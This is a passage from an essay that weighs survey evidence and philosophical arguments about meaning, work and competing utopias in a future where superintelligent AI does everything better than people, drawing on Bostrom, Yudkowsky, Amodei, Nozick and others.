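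People value reality partly for the company of particular people. In 2018 Weijers asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine with no other real people in it, and 42% thought they should accept. Among another 101 who were told that their families and friends had all moved into machines of their own and were out of reach, 68% thought so. This supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on real relationships but fits less well with his warning against artificially perfect partners. The machine offered "enhanced versions" of the missing people, and two-thirds of the second group were willing to live with those when they could not reach the real ones.

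### How much of a good thing people would choose

The experience machine offers unlimited pleasure to people who give up reality. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked how much of various good things people would choose if they had to give up nothing. They surveyed 2,392 adults in nine places, including Chile, Russia and Hong Kong. They then surveyed people in 27 countries, with a sample of 5,650 after excluding anyone who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check. Respondents rated their ideal happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem from 0 to 100. They also gave their ideal IQ, and their ideal lifespan with and without a pill for eternal youth.

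Most people didn't ask for the maximum. Average ratings mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the nine-place survey, more than a third wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted complete happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, where 100 is the population average. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, rising only to 120 if people could stay young forever, although 29% of people wrote "forever".

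The researchers had predicted lower ideals in places shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, because these traditions treat good and bad as connected and always changing. In the larger survey, people in these countries chose an average ideal of 72 for themselves, compared with 78 elsewhere. Their median ideal lifespan, if they could stay young forever, was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. National averages for the ideals people chose for themselves ranged from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico.

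The Philippines and Indonesia, which the researchers had classed with the other group, had some of the highest ideals of all, which counts against the idea that Asian respondents simply avoid the ends of a scale. The cultural difference is small. It accounts for about 3% of the variation between people after adjusting for age, income and similar factors, and it more or less disappeared when the researchers asked about an ideal society instead of an ideal self. They didn't measure anyone's style of thinking directly, so their explanation of the pattern remains a plausible guess.

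These answers support fun theory's rejection of a life of uninterrupted bliss. They fit less well with Yudkowsky's picture of people who grow smarter for centuries, since the typical respondent wanted to be fairly bright and to live to 120.

However, the survey's wording probably lowered some answers. A happiness score of 100 meant never being sad, even at a friend's funeral, so a person could reject it and still want far more joy than she has. The IQ question came with a chart that labelled 130 "above average" and 160 "exceptionally gifted", which gave people little reason to think of anything higher. People also had to choose a lifespan in advance, and someone who writes 120 at forty may well want another decade at 119. The survey had no question about the slow growth with no fixed end that Yudkowsky proposed.

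### Getting used to good fortune

Surveys about perfect worlds ask people to guess how they would feel, but some groups have already experienced one part of such a world, which is life without an ordinary job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these groups, including retirees, lottery winners and the unemployed.

Retirement suddenly gives people a lot of free time, usually along with less money and declining health. In one study that followed people through it, wellbeing hardly changed for about 70%, fell and then recovered for about 25%, and improved for about 5%. The study found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but it included only people who lived for roughly eight years or more after retiring. These results support the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's test of the ordinary day.

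People don't adapt to everything, though. Unemployed people tend to feel worse the longer they are out of work, and researchers in Germany found that the effect lasted at least five years after people found new jobs. If people don't always get used to misfortune, they may not get used to some kinds of good fortune either, and they could build a future around those.

Yudkowsky's own remedy was for life to keep improving. Nozick similarly argued in 1989 that most people would prefer a life of rising happiness to one of falling happiness with the same total. He thought they would even give up some happiness to have it rise. He didn't survey anyone, and his comparison with a falling life doesn't show whether improvement is better than a life that is equally wonderful throughout, which Yudkowsky's critics preferred.

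### Challenge and purpose without a job

In several studies of lottery winners in Sweden and the United States, 85% to 89% kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one American study. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. Winners were more likely to stay if their jobs were psychologically rewarding, which is some evidence that people value absorbing work for its own sake.

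People predict something different about themselves. *What is Work For?* (2026) draws on a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A majority would leave their job if they were guaranteed their current salary as an income, while one-fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. These answers aren't strictly comparable with the finding about lottery winners, who have both the prize and their wages if they keep working. Anyone planning a world without jobs should be wary of relying on either result alone.

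Evidence that people need difficulty is less direct. Researchers who compared countries with different retirement rules found that early retirement causes a marked drop in cognitive ability, so minds seem to suffer from lack of use. Volunteering and hobbies are associated with better health and mood in old age, and in some studies the benefits of volunteering appear at one hour a week, much less purposeful activity than a full-time job provides. But healthy, cheerful people may also be more likely to volunteer. These studies mostly measure memory, health and satisfaction, and a person can do well on all three without ever being absorbed in a hard problem.

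Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs. Yet some research finds that their average mood is about the same, because many people don't enjoy work much and unemployed people have more time for leisure. Yudkowsky's test of the ordinary day could miss this loss of satisfaction if the person imagining the day considers only mood. The loss is what we would expect if people care about more than their experiences, although money worries and stigma also contribute to it.

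Losing a job can do severe harm. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, the death rate of people who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the first year and still 11% higher twenty years later. Whether people chose to stop working matters a great deal. The 20–30% of retirees who feel they were forced out do worse than those who left willingly. Unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same, apparently because nobody expects them to work any more.

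This last finding gives some reason for optimism about a world where nobody needs a job, because the shame of being out of work might fade if everyone were in the same position. But every group that Chan and colleagues reviewed lives in a society where most working-age adults have jobs, so we can't tell from these groups how large that effect would be.

### What people want from a future with AI

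Several recent surveys cover life in a future where AI does most tasks. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 1,041 people in 64 countries chose between two such societies. One guaranteed everyone a job, with shorter hours and better conditions than today, and the other guaranteed everyone an income. Of the respondents, 52% chose the guaranteed job and 39% chose the guaranteed income.

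Supporters of guaranteed jobs talked about identity, purpose and companionship. Supporters of guaranteed income wanted to do meaningful things without having to earn a living from them. The two groups therefore agreed more about the good life than the vote suggests, and disagreed mainly about whether jobs should provide it. Only 27% said their own job was good by their own standards, so few were defending the jobs they had. The sample came from an online panel, and two-thirds of it was under 35.

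Americans also seem reluctant to give up jobs. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose Research poll of 12,000 people. Young people and non-voters were the keenest on a world where machines do the work and people pursue their interests, but even among them fewer than 30% thought it would be good. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), nearly 1,000 voters wrote about how people could earn a living and find purpose as AI does more of the work. They most often suggested work that depends on human contact, such as nursing, teaching and therapy.

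People mostly say they hope AI will relieve present troubles. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) includes answers from 330 people chosen to match the American population. The most frequent hopes were for better services such as medicine, with 74 mentions, and for machines to take over repetitive tasks, with 65. Better creative thinking had 18 mentions. The most frequent fear by far was losing jobs, with 144 mentions.

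The largest collection of answers is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. An AI interviewer asked 80,508 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then sorted the replies by each person's main wish. About 19% wanted to do better work, 14% wanted to grow or heal as people, and 11% wanted time for family, friends and leisure. The respondents already liked AI enough to use it, and they were asked about AI rather than an ideal life.

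When the interviewer asked what lay behind each wish, many people who had first mentioned productivity said they really wanted more time with their families. One worker in Colombia was glad to have cooked with their mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

### What such answers can show

If one follow-up question can change what people say they want, their first answers are weak evidence of what they would want after long thought. Wording also matters. Seven or eight years ago, Weijers found 16% acceptance with Nozick's original text and 42% with a cleaner version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another experiment in which acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when a pill replaced the machine. The pill changes how people feel without hiding the world from them, so some of that rise reflects a real difference between the offers. Opinions may also shift as virtual reality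 becomes more ordinary.

The surveys are better evidence of what people want now than of what they would want in a very different future. Fun theory matches present tastes reasonably well in valuing real relationships and purposeful activity and in rejecting endless bliss. It matches them less well on very long lives and greatly increased intelligence, which many people say they don't want. But they are judging lives that nobody has lived, and Yudkowsky expected a good future to seem strange to people today.

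It is also unclear which of these preferences would survive reflection. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, treats attachment to the status quo as a bias that distorts people's judgement of the machine. A woman who learned that this bias had shaped her refusal might change her mind, or she might reply that she loves her own life and friends and doesn't consider that a mistake.

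Philosophers are perhaps the closest we have to a group that has already reflected on the question. Löhr tested them in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* and found them only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers misread or embellished the scenario, compared with 39% of the others. The philosophers may have been at a disadvantage, though, because for decades their textbooks had presented refusing the machine as the right answer.

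## What is left for people to do when machines do everything better

A retiree who volunteers for an hour a week and a lottery winner who goes back to her old job are both doing something that somebody needs done. If a superintelligence could do every task better than any person, their efforts would make no practical difference, however comfortable their lives were. Bostrom (2024) examines this problem in *Deep Utopia*, a book of more than 500 pages. He had written about how advanced AI could go wrong in *Superintelligence*, and in this book he supposes that it goes right.

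### A solved world

Bostrom imagines a "solved world", where people have built superintelligence safely and used it well. He calls this world "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose requires human effort. Most earlier utopias still had problems but handled them better, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Book Review*. Their citizens fall ill but get excellent free health care, whereas in Bostrom's world nobody has to fall ill. A few things stay scarce even there. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, gives the example of winning a contest, which not everyone can do.

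Bostrom thinks about such a remote world now because people may soon have to choose what kind of future they want, and because extreme conditions can show what our values consist of, much as a particle accelerator does for matter. Hammerton (2024), in a review that shares the book's title, *Deep Utopia*, thought these were excellent reasons but complained that Bostrom never returns to them.

### When nobody needs a job

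A cellist might earn part of her living by playing at weddings, and practise because she enjoys it and wants to improve. In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work better and more cheaply. Nobody would need to hire her, but she would have plenty to live on, and practising would still be the only way for her to become a better cellist.

Some jobs might survive because customers want a human being to do them. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples. A couple might also want a human cellist at their wedding. For everyone else, Bostrom proposes a "leisure culture" that would teach people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, games and conversation. He considers the loss of jobs a relatively superficial problem, and Hammerton found this part of the book especially persuasive.

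Much of the public is less relaxed about it. Chan and colleagues cite an American poll in which 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. They also describe the risk of depending on others for income, which a leisure culture wouldn't remove. In 2001 most Gulf states employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. These well-paid jobs can keep people happy, but they leave them dependent on whoever provides the money. Similarly, people who rely on a spouse's income find it harder to leave an unhappy relationship. The cellist might have a wonderful life in shallow redundancy and still have no way to protect it if her income stopped.

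Lederman (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, considers two other things people could lose along with work. One is discovery. Lederman, a philosopher, grew up believing that making a discovery is one way for a life to go well, and nobody can be the first to discover something a machine has already found. He changed his mind by imagining that an alien had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Fleming's life would be no worse, since he still saved all those people. But the example only changes whether Fleming was first. He still found penicillin for himself, an experience that someone who can look up every answer also loses, unless she decides not to look.

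The other is service, work that meets other people's needs. Lederman thinks it is good in itself and would disappear if machines met every important need. He accepts this as a real loss but not an overall one, because the same change would end much suffering and bad work. He asks what could be more narcissistic than regretting the end of other people's diseases because it removes your chance to be a hero. Agatonović (2025) is more worried, since work has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves. Lederman traces a similar idea to the young Karl Marx, who thought people fulfil their nature by producing what others need, and he suspects the idea reflects how he and Marx were brought up.

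### When effort loses its practical point

People without jobs still shop, exercise, study and raise children, partly for practical reasons. In deep redundancy, machines take over the practical part as well. A system that knows someone's tastes well enough can choose her clothes better than she can. Tiny robots can condition her muscles while she sleeps, so she doesn't need to exercise to stay fit.

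Learning is harder to replace. Bostrom told Bi that to download a skill into a brain, a machine would have to read the current state of perhaps trillions of synapses, the connections between brain cells, and work out what they encode. It would then have to find and physically make changes that add the skill without damaging what is already there or altering the person's character too much. He thinks this needs a mature superintelligence. Until one exists, the cellist has to practise, but afterwards she could go from beginner to playing all of Bach's cello suites overnight.

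*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives another reason to keep studying. A person who can delegate a task still has to understand enough to question the system's goals, judge its reasons, and refuse or change the result. This is a good argument in a world of shallow redundancy. In a solved world, a machine could install that understanding too, but she would have to trust the machine to give her the ability to question it.

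Bostrom extends the argument to parents. A robot might be better than they are at changing nappies, teaching and giving comfort, but he told Bi that replacing a parent would destroy something of value, even if the robot looked identical and nobody ever noticed. The child has a relationship with a particular person, and continuing it is worthwhile in itself. That gives parents a reason to keep raising their children themselves, though this would take only a small part of a life that lasted for centuries.

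### Changing one's own mind

In the most extreme version of the solved world, people can also redesign their minds at will. The cellist could make herself love practising scales for ten hours a day. She could feel as she would after a triumphant concert without touching a cello, or stop caring about music.

This makes boredom easy to cure. Alexander notes that, in the worst case, people could live in perfect bliss, and could add an overwhelming sense of meaning if bliss felt too empty. The remaining worry is that their feelings would be mistaken. Bostrom distinguishes being bored from leading a boring life. His example is Peer, the contented carver of table legs who horrified Yudkowsky. Peer no longer feels bored, but his days are as repetitive as ever.

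The same power weakens the cellist's other reasons for playing. If she can be equally satisfied with or without the instrument, she can no longer judge by her satisfaction whether playing is worthwhile. She has to care about something besides how she feels, as most people in the experience machine surveys seemed to.

### Bostrom's five defences

According to The Independent, Bostrom sets up "five rings of defence" against futility. The simplest is pleasure, which could be far more intense than anything people feel now. The next is richer experience. With better hearing and memory, the cellist might notice patterns in a sonata that no listener today can follow.

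She might eventually run out of profound music. Bostrom replies that some pleasures don't depend on discovering anything, and that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century before. The number is one more than the number of Peer's table legs, presumably on purpose. Yudkowsky treated the legs as a waste of a mind, but Bostrom thinks a life can include plenty of pleasant repetition.

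The remaining defences involve doing things. People can do an activity for its own sake, so the cellist can play because she likes playing. They can also adopt what Bostrom calls an artificial purpose. The cellist might decide to learn a concerto by practice alone, without the brain edit, much as climbers on Everest refuse a helicopter. Finally, people have ties to one another and to traditions. If her daughter wants to hear her mother play, a better performance by a machine won't do. And if her grandmother asked the family to keep playing an old tune, only a family member can fulfil the request.

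Alexander reads Bostrom's suggestions as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Some would insist on making a difference to somebody else. For them, Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and could alter her own brain to keep the pledge if necessary. The climber then has someone to save from sadness, and the person who pledged has helped by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander finds this gimmicky and prefers the more natural example of playing in a match that a whole community cares about. For people who reject even that, Bostrom suggests religious ritual and honouring the wishes of ancestors.

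Alexander doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from your genes and training plan exactly how much you would lift in two years, the contest might be decided by who missed a training session to attend a funeral. With artificial bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one and win. He also has doubts about prayer in a world where people have no unmet needs and may have found out which religion, if any, is true. But his argument works best against contests that measure an ability, so it doesn't affect the cellist's promise to her grandmother, which isn't a test of how well she plays.

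Bostrom also has to answer philosophers who think a meaningful life requires more than pastimes. As Hammerton explains Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which nobody in deep utopia could do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good things around us. He also develops his own theory, in which meaning comes from a purpose that fills much of a person's life and reaches beyond her everyday concerns. She could have such a purpose without producing anything useful.

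Hammerton found this plausible, but pointed out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against other theories. He also doesn't say how much beauty or pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Other reviewers were blunter. One, whom Robin Hanson quotes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, complained that Bostrom builds up to the main question and then runs out of time on page 427. The book takes the form of a week of fictional lectures, and a dean cuts the last one short. Bostrom gives good reasons to think that people in a solved world would still have worthwhile things to do, but he doesn't settle whether those things would be enough.

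### Yudkowsky and the Culture

Yudkowsky had approached the problem about fifteen years earlier through the science fiction of Iain M. Banks. Many of Banks's novels are about the Culture, a civilisation formed from seven or eight humanoid species, according to his *A few notes on The Culture*. Its citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health and have glands that release pleasant drugs on command. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the large ships and habitats. The one desire the Culture can't satisfy internally is the urge not to feel useless, so an organisation called Contact studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes intervenes in them.

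In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children are supposed to save Narnia from the White Witch, but Aslan gathers the armies before the children arrive and then defeats her himself. The story would make more sense without him. The Culture has the same problem, because "the humans need to be needed" and the Minds can manage without them.

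He doesn't think Contact solves this, since a Mind could do Contact's good works better and faster. Relieving suffering, like curing cancer, can't be a permanent purpose anyway. If life in the Culture is good, it needs no outside justification, and if it isn't, the Culture should change how its people live. *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a later criticism, similarly argues that the work of Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service, is a sham because the Minds could build agents more effective than any of the characters who work for it.

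A reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that the humans need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the Minds need the humans. The same reader mentioned a handful of humans in the novels who always make the right decision and whom the Culture greatly respects, but their example doesn't show that the other citizens are needed.

Yudkowsky suggests either keeping superintelligences off the humans' playing field or creating people whose emotions don't depend on being needed. For people already alive, he prefers the first option. They would gradually grow more intelligent, perhaps becoming Minds themselves, and would decide what sort of galaxy to create. He doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he wants the first one to have no experiences of its own if possible, because creating a new kind of conscious being is a huge step that nobody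 can undo. He also didn't think he had the right to decide for everyone else that humanity should hand over the leading role.

One reader pointed out that among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately, and would then overshadow everyone else just as the machines would have. The reader thought it an odd moral position to hold her back because others aren't ready. Yudkowsky's plan therefore seems to need either a limit on the speed of self-improvement or people who don't mind being left behind.

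### Whether restraint makes a purpose fake

Bostrom accepts that machines can do everything better and looks for things worth doing anyway. Yudkowsky wants machines to leave some important things undone so that people can do them. He would probably count the Everest pledge among the "cute little roles" that he says can't supply meaning. But his own solution also depends on restraint, since the system that stays out of human affairs could presumably manage them better.

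A useful check is whether the result would have been different if the person had acted differently. The cellist who refuses the brain edit passes because she won't learn the concerto unless she practises. Her goal was to learn it by practising, so the edit would no more achieve it than a taxi would help someone run a marathon. People still play chess, although computers have been able to beat the best human players since the late 1990s.

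Suppose a superintelligence can cure a disease but holds back so that doctors have something to do. A doctor's work would pass the same check, because whether each patient lives really does depend on her. But the arrangement would still be terrible, since some patients would die to give her a purpose. Yudkowsky's own exception for emergencies rules it out. Restraint is easiest to defend when the person who gains the purpose also bears the harm. That condition excludes much of the work people now find most important.

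The pledge passes in an artificial way. The sad person would feel better if the climber reached the top, but she became sad to give him a reason to climb, and she could release him from the task. The cellist's daughter, however, already wanted to hear her mother play, and nobody created that wish to keep her mother busy.

Danger is a harder case. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the machines' help is unavailable, so that a climber who falls can die. Alexander asks what should happen if she shouts from a crevasse that she has changed her mind. If the machines rescue her, she was never in much danger, but if they don't, she dies because of a choice she now regrets. He wonders about agreeing on a safe word beforehand, but then she has an escape route on every climb, like the always-visible corridor in Yudkowsky's imaginary computer game.

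Yudkowsky's proposal is somewhere between these cases. If a superintelligence stays away whatever happens, people's decisions about their future have real consequences, including disastrous ones. If it would step in to prevent a catastrophe, their decisions still matter, but less. A teenager who cooks dinner while a parent watches the stove has still cooked dinner. It would be different if the parent secretly corrected the seasoning every time. People would therefore need to know when the machine would intervene, and have good reason to believe it wouldn't do so at other times.

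### Amodei's optimism and Zhou's refusal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks much of the worry about meaning is mistaken. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys video games, swimming and cycling up mountains, though none of them produces economic value. He expects people to get most of their meaning from relationships, and thinks they could still spend years on very difficult projects. He adds that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless, and that they would have been wrong about our lives.

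These examples show that people can enjoy an activity when others are better at it, but not that people can manage without being needed. A mediocre nurse's patients still depend on her. The comparison with hunter-gatherers has the same weakness, because their descendants stopped hunting and found other work that somebody needed. Amodei's answer is strongest for shallow redundancy, where Bostrom is also optimistic.

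Amodei finds the economic side harder. He expects people to remain useful at first through comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. If AI does 90% of a job, people can specialise in the other 10% and become more productive. But he thinks that in the long run AI will be too capable and cheap for this to continue. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated why. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they might produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If the resources that support the human could support a second Mind instead, the two Minds could produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. For the long run, Amodei mentions a universal basic income, or an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people, and says that nobody has a good answer yet.

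Amodei ends his essay by praising the Culture. In *The Player of Games*, the Banks novel that Yudkowsky recommended to newcomers, a Culture citizen beats a ruthless emperor at the game that decides who rules his empire. Amodei sees this as an example of how fairness and cooperation can win. He doesn't discuss Yudkowsky's complaint that the Culture's humans are unnecessary.

The writer Jack Despain Zhou read Amodei's essay and didn't want the future it describes. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, summarises that future as AI doing everything essential while people live off the benefits under "loving, paternalistic intelligences". This summary is harsher than the essay, since Amodei leaves the economic arrangements open and says people will probably have to fight for good ones. But Zhou's main objection doesn't depend on these details. He wants a future in which people can perfect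 themselves, and rejects any in which they become irrelevant, even if a machine has solved all their problems.

Part of Zhou's complaint is about skill. He worked for years on a writing style of his own, and he now notices the style of Anthropic's Claude in other people's slides, emails and videos. A friend of his who had never run *Pokémon Blue* before asked Claude to improve a tool-assisted speedrun of the game, which is a run planned with the help of software, and had a world record within a couple of days. Amodei could reply that players who miss the old challenge can keep a separate leaderboard for runs made without AI. That would be a perfectly good artificial purpose, in Bostrom's sense.

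An agreement to keep AI out of a game wouldn't satisfy Zhou, because he also objects to letting any single power decide what happens to everyone else. People could make such an agreement and still have no say in how the world is run. They could fill their days with hobbies and friendships, as Amodei expects, but have no part in anything beyond their own circle.

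## Letting people live in different worlds of their choice

Several writers have proposed futures in which people sort themselves into many small utopias. Amodei and Zhou wouldn't have to agree about the future if each could move to a society that suited him. One could enjoy his friends and his bicycle while machines ran the economy, and the other could join a settlement that had banned such machines. Nobody would have to choose one way of life for everyone, but somebody would still have to run the arrangement, and Zhou objected to that kind of power.

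### Nozick's framework

The best-known version is in part III of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which also contains the experience machine. In the first two parts, Nozick argues that only a minimal state is legitimate, one that protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. According to Bader's *The framework for utopia*, the third part is meant to show that such a state is also an inspiring ideal.

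Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which any world you imagine comes into existence with you in it. Everyone else there has the same power, so anyone who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and leave. The blog post *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that leaving or creating a world takes no effort or resources in this model. People stop moving when they reach a stable world, where nobody can imagine an alternative that they would prefer and that they believe would last if its inhabitants were also free to leave.

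Suppose a man imagines a kingdom where 99 servants give him half of everything they grow. The servants can imagine the same fields without a king, so they leave. He would still like to have his kingdom, but it would empty every time he created it. He can only keep the company of people who are better off with him there. People may stay for friendship and community as well as for wealth, as a study guide from SuperSummary notes. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave an "association", and one that some people may not leave an "east-berlin".

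In the real world, nobody can create ideal neighbours, and moving is expensive. People have to find out what other communities are like, and some communities will pollute or attack others. Nozick's practical proposal is therefore a framework in which people are free to start any community they like, try it out and leave. A community can be communist or puritanical, provided its members joined freely. He thought nobody knew enough to design the best society in advance, so he relied on people leaving bad communities.

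One weakness of this test is that people stay in a world if they can't imagine a better one, so a sect can look stable because it has taught its children that everywhere else is hell. People whom no community wants would also have a problem, because nobody in a solved world could earn a place by working, and an unpopular person might have little else to offer.

### Archipelago

Scott Alexander came to a similar idea through a problem with liberalism. Liberals usually say that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If only violence and theft count as harm, nobody can object to a billboard that persuades people to smoke. If indirect harms count too, people go back to fighting over whether gay marriage or home schooling damages society. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), Alexander imagines people who want different rules living apart.

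A wizard reveals an unknown group of islands and gives a free ship to any group big enough to start a colony. Conservatives set up a community that shows only wholesome films, and dieters set up one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. A united government, UniGov, stops the communities from invading one another, causing damage across borders (for example, by emitting too much carbon), or broadcasting media into places that don't want it.

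UniGov's most important job is to protect children. If conservative Christians have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, she can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight out. If her community tries to stop her, UniGov destroys it. Because an abused child may not know she can leave, UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Every child must take a class about the other communities and how to reach them.

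Alexander thinks libertarians, conservatives and leftists could each see this as their own utopia. He concedes that oppressed people shouldn't have to leave home, but thinks being able to leave is much better than being stuck.

Alexander also says that UniGov does very little, which is hard to believe because it has an army, a climate policy and a compulsory school subject, and it taxes people who leave a high-tax community after their children have had a free education there. The school subject conflicts with UniGov's rule that each community decides how much contact it has with outside ideas. He is probably right to make an exception for children, since otherwise the right to leave would be of little use to them. But UniGov then has to decide what counts as a fair picture of the world, and the strictest communities came to the islands to get away from other people's ideas of what that is.

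### ELYSIUM

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give each person a separate utopia. Each person would have an AI, called an Advocate, that works out what they would want and builds it. One commenter expected these utopias to be virtual, because nobody would want theirs limited by the laws of physics, and suggested that a superintelligence could simply give everyone an equal share of computing power.

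An Advocate can create companions as well as scenery, which brings back something close to Nozick's imaginary model. The proposal therefore lets an Advocate create only minds that enthusiastically consent to existing, and forbids it to torture them. It also forbids anyone to use a utopia as a weapon against anyone else.

A mind can't consent to anything before it exists, so the Advocate presumably has to predict that it would consent. An Advocate that designs the mind can also design it to consent. Thomas Cederborg, another commenter, used this loophole in his objection. Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics like Steve. Bob's Advocate can't harm Steve, so it creates "OldSteve", a version of him who thinks he has a duty to exist and who suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. OldSteve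 has consented and nobody is torturing him, so the Advocate has broken no rule. But Steve would be horrified, because he regards OldSteve as himself.

Roko's main reply was a "cosmic block" that would prevent Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. If it worked, it would stop the attack on Steve, but Roko admitted that an Advocate could still invent new people and harm them slightly. He expected most people to want a world with themselves at the top of the social ladder, which puts somebody else at the bottom. He suggested requiring informed consent and checking how much of each mind's life was miserable. He was reluctant to ban such companions altogether, because they might have enjoyed their lives.

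Nozick's imagined neighbours have more protection because they can leave at any time, but that right wouldn't help a mind designed never to want to leave.

Cederborg thought that patching loopholes was hopeless, because an Advocate that wants to hurt somebody will be cleverer than the people who wrote the rules. He would rather give each person influence over the wishes that any powerful AI adopts about her. This deals with the cause of Steve's problem, but it gives up on letting Bob have everything he wants.

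### What abundance can't settle

*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) points out that two people who each want an apple have no quarrel if there are two apples. The same is true of planets. If Ada wants a planet of quiet farms and Ben wants a planet-sized city with bullfights, at least one of them will be disappointed unless there are two planets, in which case both can have what they want.

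Clara wants nobody to torment animals anywhere. She can keep her own planet free of bullfights, but she can't stop the bullfights on Ben's. If each of the three gets 1,000 planets instead of one, Ada and Ben are still happy, but Clara may be worse off, because Ben can now hold bullfights on 1,000 planets.

Roko thought most people care far more about their own surroundings than about the rest of the universe. He had no fully satisfactory answer for people like Clara, but he suggested letting anyone cancel a computation by giving up as many resources as it uses. This would destroy both sides' resources, so they would have a strong reason to negotiate first.

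Cederborg replied that people with modest needs could use this rule to kill. Suppose everyone has 100 units of computing power, and ten people need only 10 units each to live well. They can give up 90 units each, or 900 in total, which is enough to wipe out nine other people. Similarly, 55 people out of 100 could spend 4,500 of their 5,500 units to destroy everything the other 45 have. Equal shares are therefore not enough to keep people safe, because safety also depends on what people may do with their shares.

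### The one-way hatch

In 2004, Yudkowsky explained why CEV should begin with humanity's shared volition instead of giving each person a separate world governed by their own. He thought separate worlds might be a good place to end up but a bad place to start. If each person's volition controlled only their own world, nobody could change the rules that divide the worlds, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. He called the choice a "one-way hatch" because a collective procedure can decide to split into individual ones, which then can't recombine.

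He gave the example of a six-month-old baby. An AI that looked only at the baby's mind might find no wish to become a human adult, because that plan exists in the baby's genes and its parents' hopes. The AI might then turn it into a strange "super-infant". In a collective procedure, other people's wishes for the baby would count too. An individual procedure would also require the programmers to define an individual correctly on their first attempt, whereas a collective could later decide to include chimpanzees, for instance.

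The same document includes an exchange with Christian Rovner, who was uncomfortable that a majority could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves," and added that libertarians don't impose their will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

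This reply wrongly equates stopping people from coercing others with coercing them. Yudkowsky did concede that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, even with the one-way hatch. He had once been a strict libertarian but had become unsure. He expected humanity's volition to add a bill of rights, but he wouldn't write one in advance because he thought he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong.

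The argument also overlooks that a collective procedure can make permanent mistakes. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80% of people were selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. They might also let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the selfish voters would lose nothing by it. An excluded minority couldn't vote its way back in. The one-way hatch is a good reason not to fix the rules between separate worlds forever, but it is a weaker reason to let a majority decide everything. The worlds could keep some shared way of amending their rules, but this would itself be a collective procedure, and somebody would have to decide how much power it had.

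### Why a pleasant future might not be enough

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future in which these problems were solved and everybody lived happily in a world of their choice could still miss most of the value humanity might have achieved. Their essay, *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), is part of the "Better Futures" series from Forethought, a research organisation.

They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve a value of 1. A guaranteed future is worth 0.6 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth at least 0.5. They also borrow the word "eutopia" but use it for any future worth at least 0.9.

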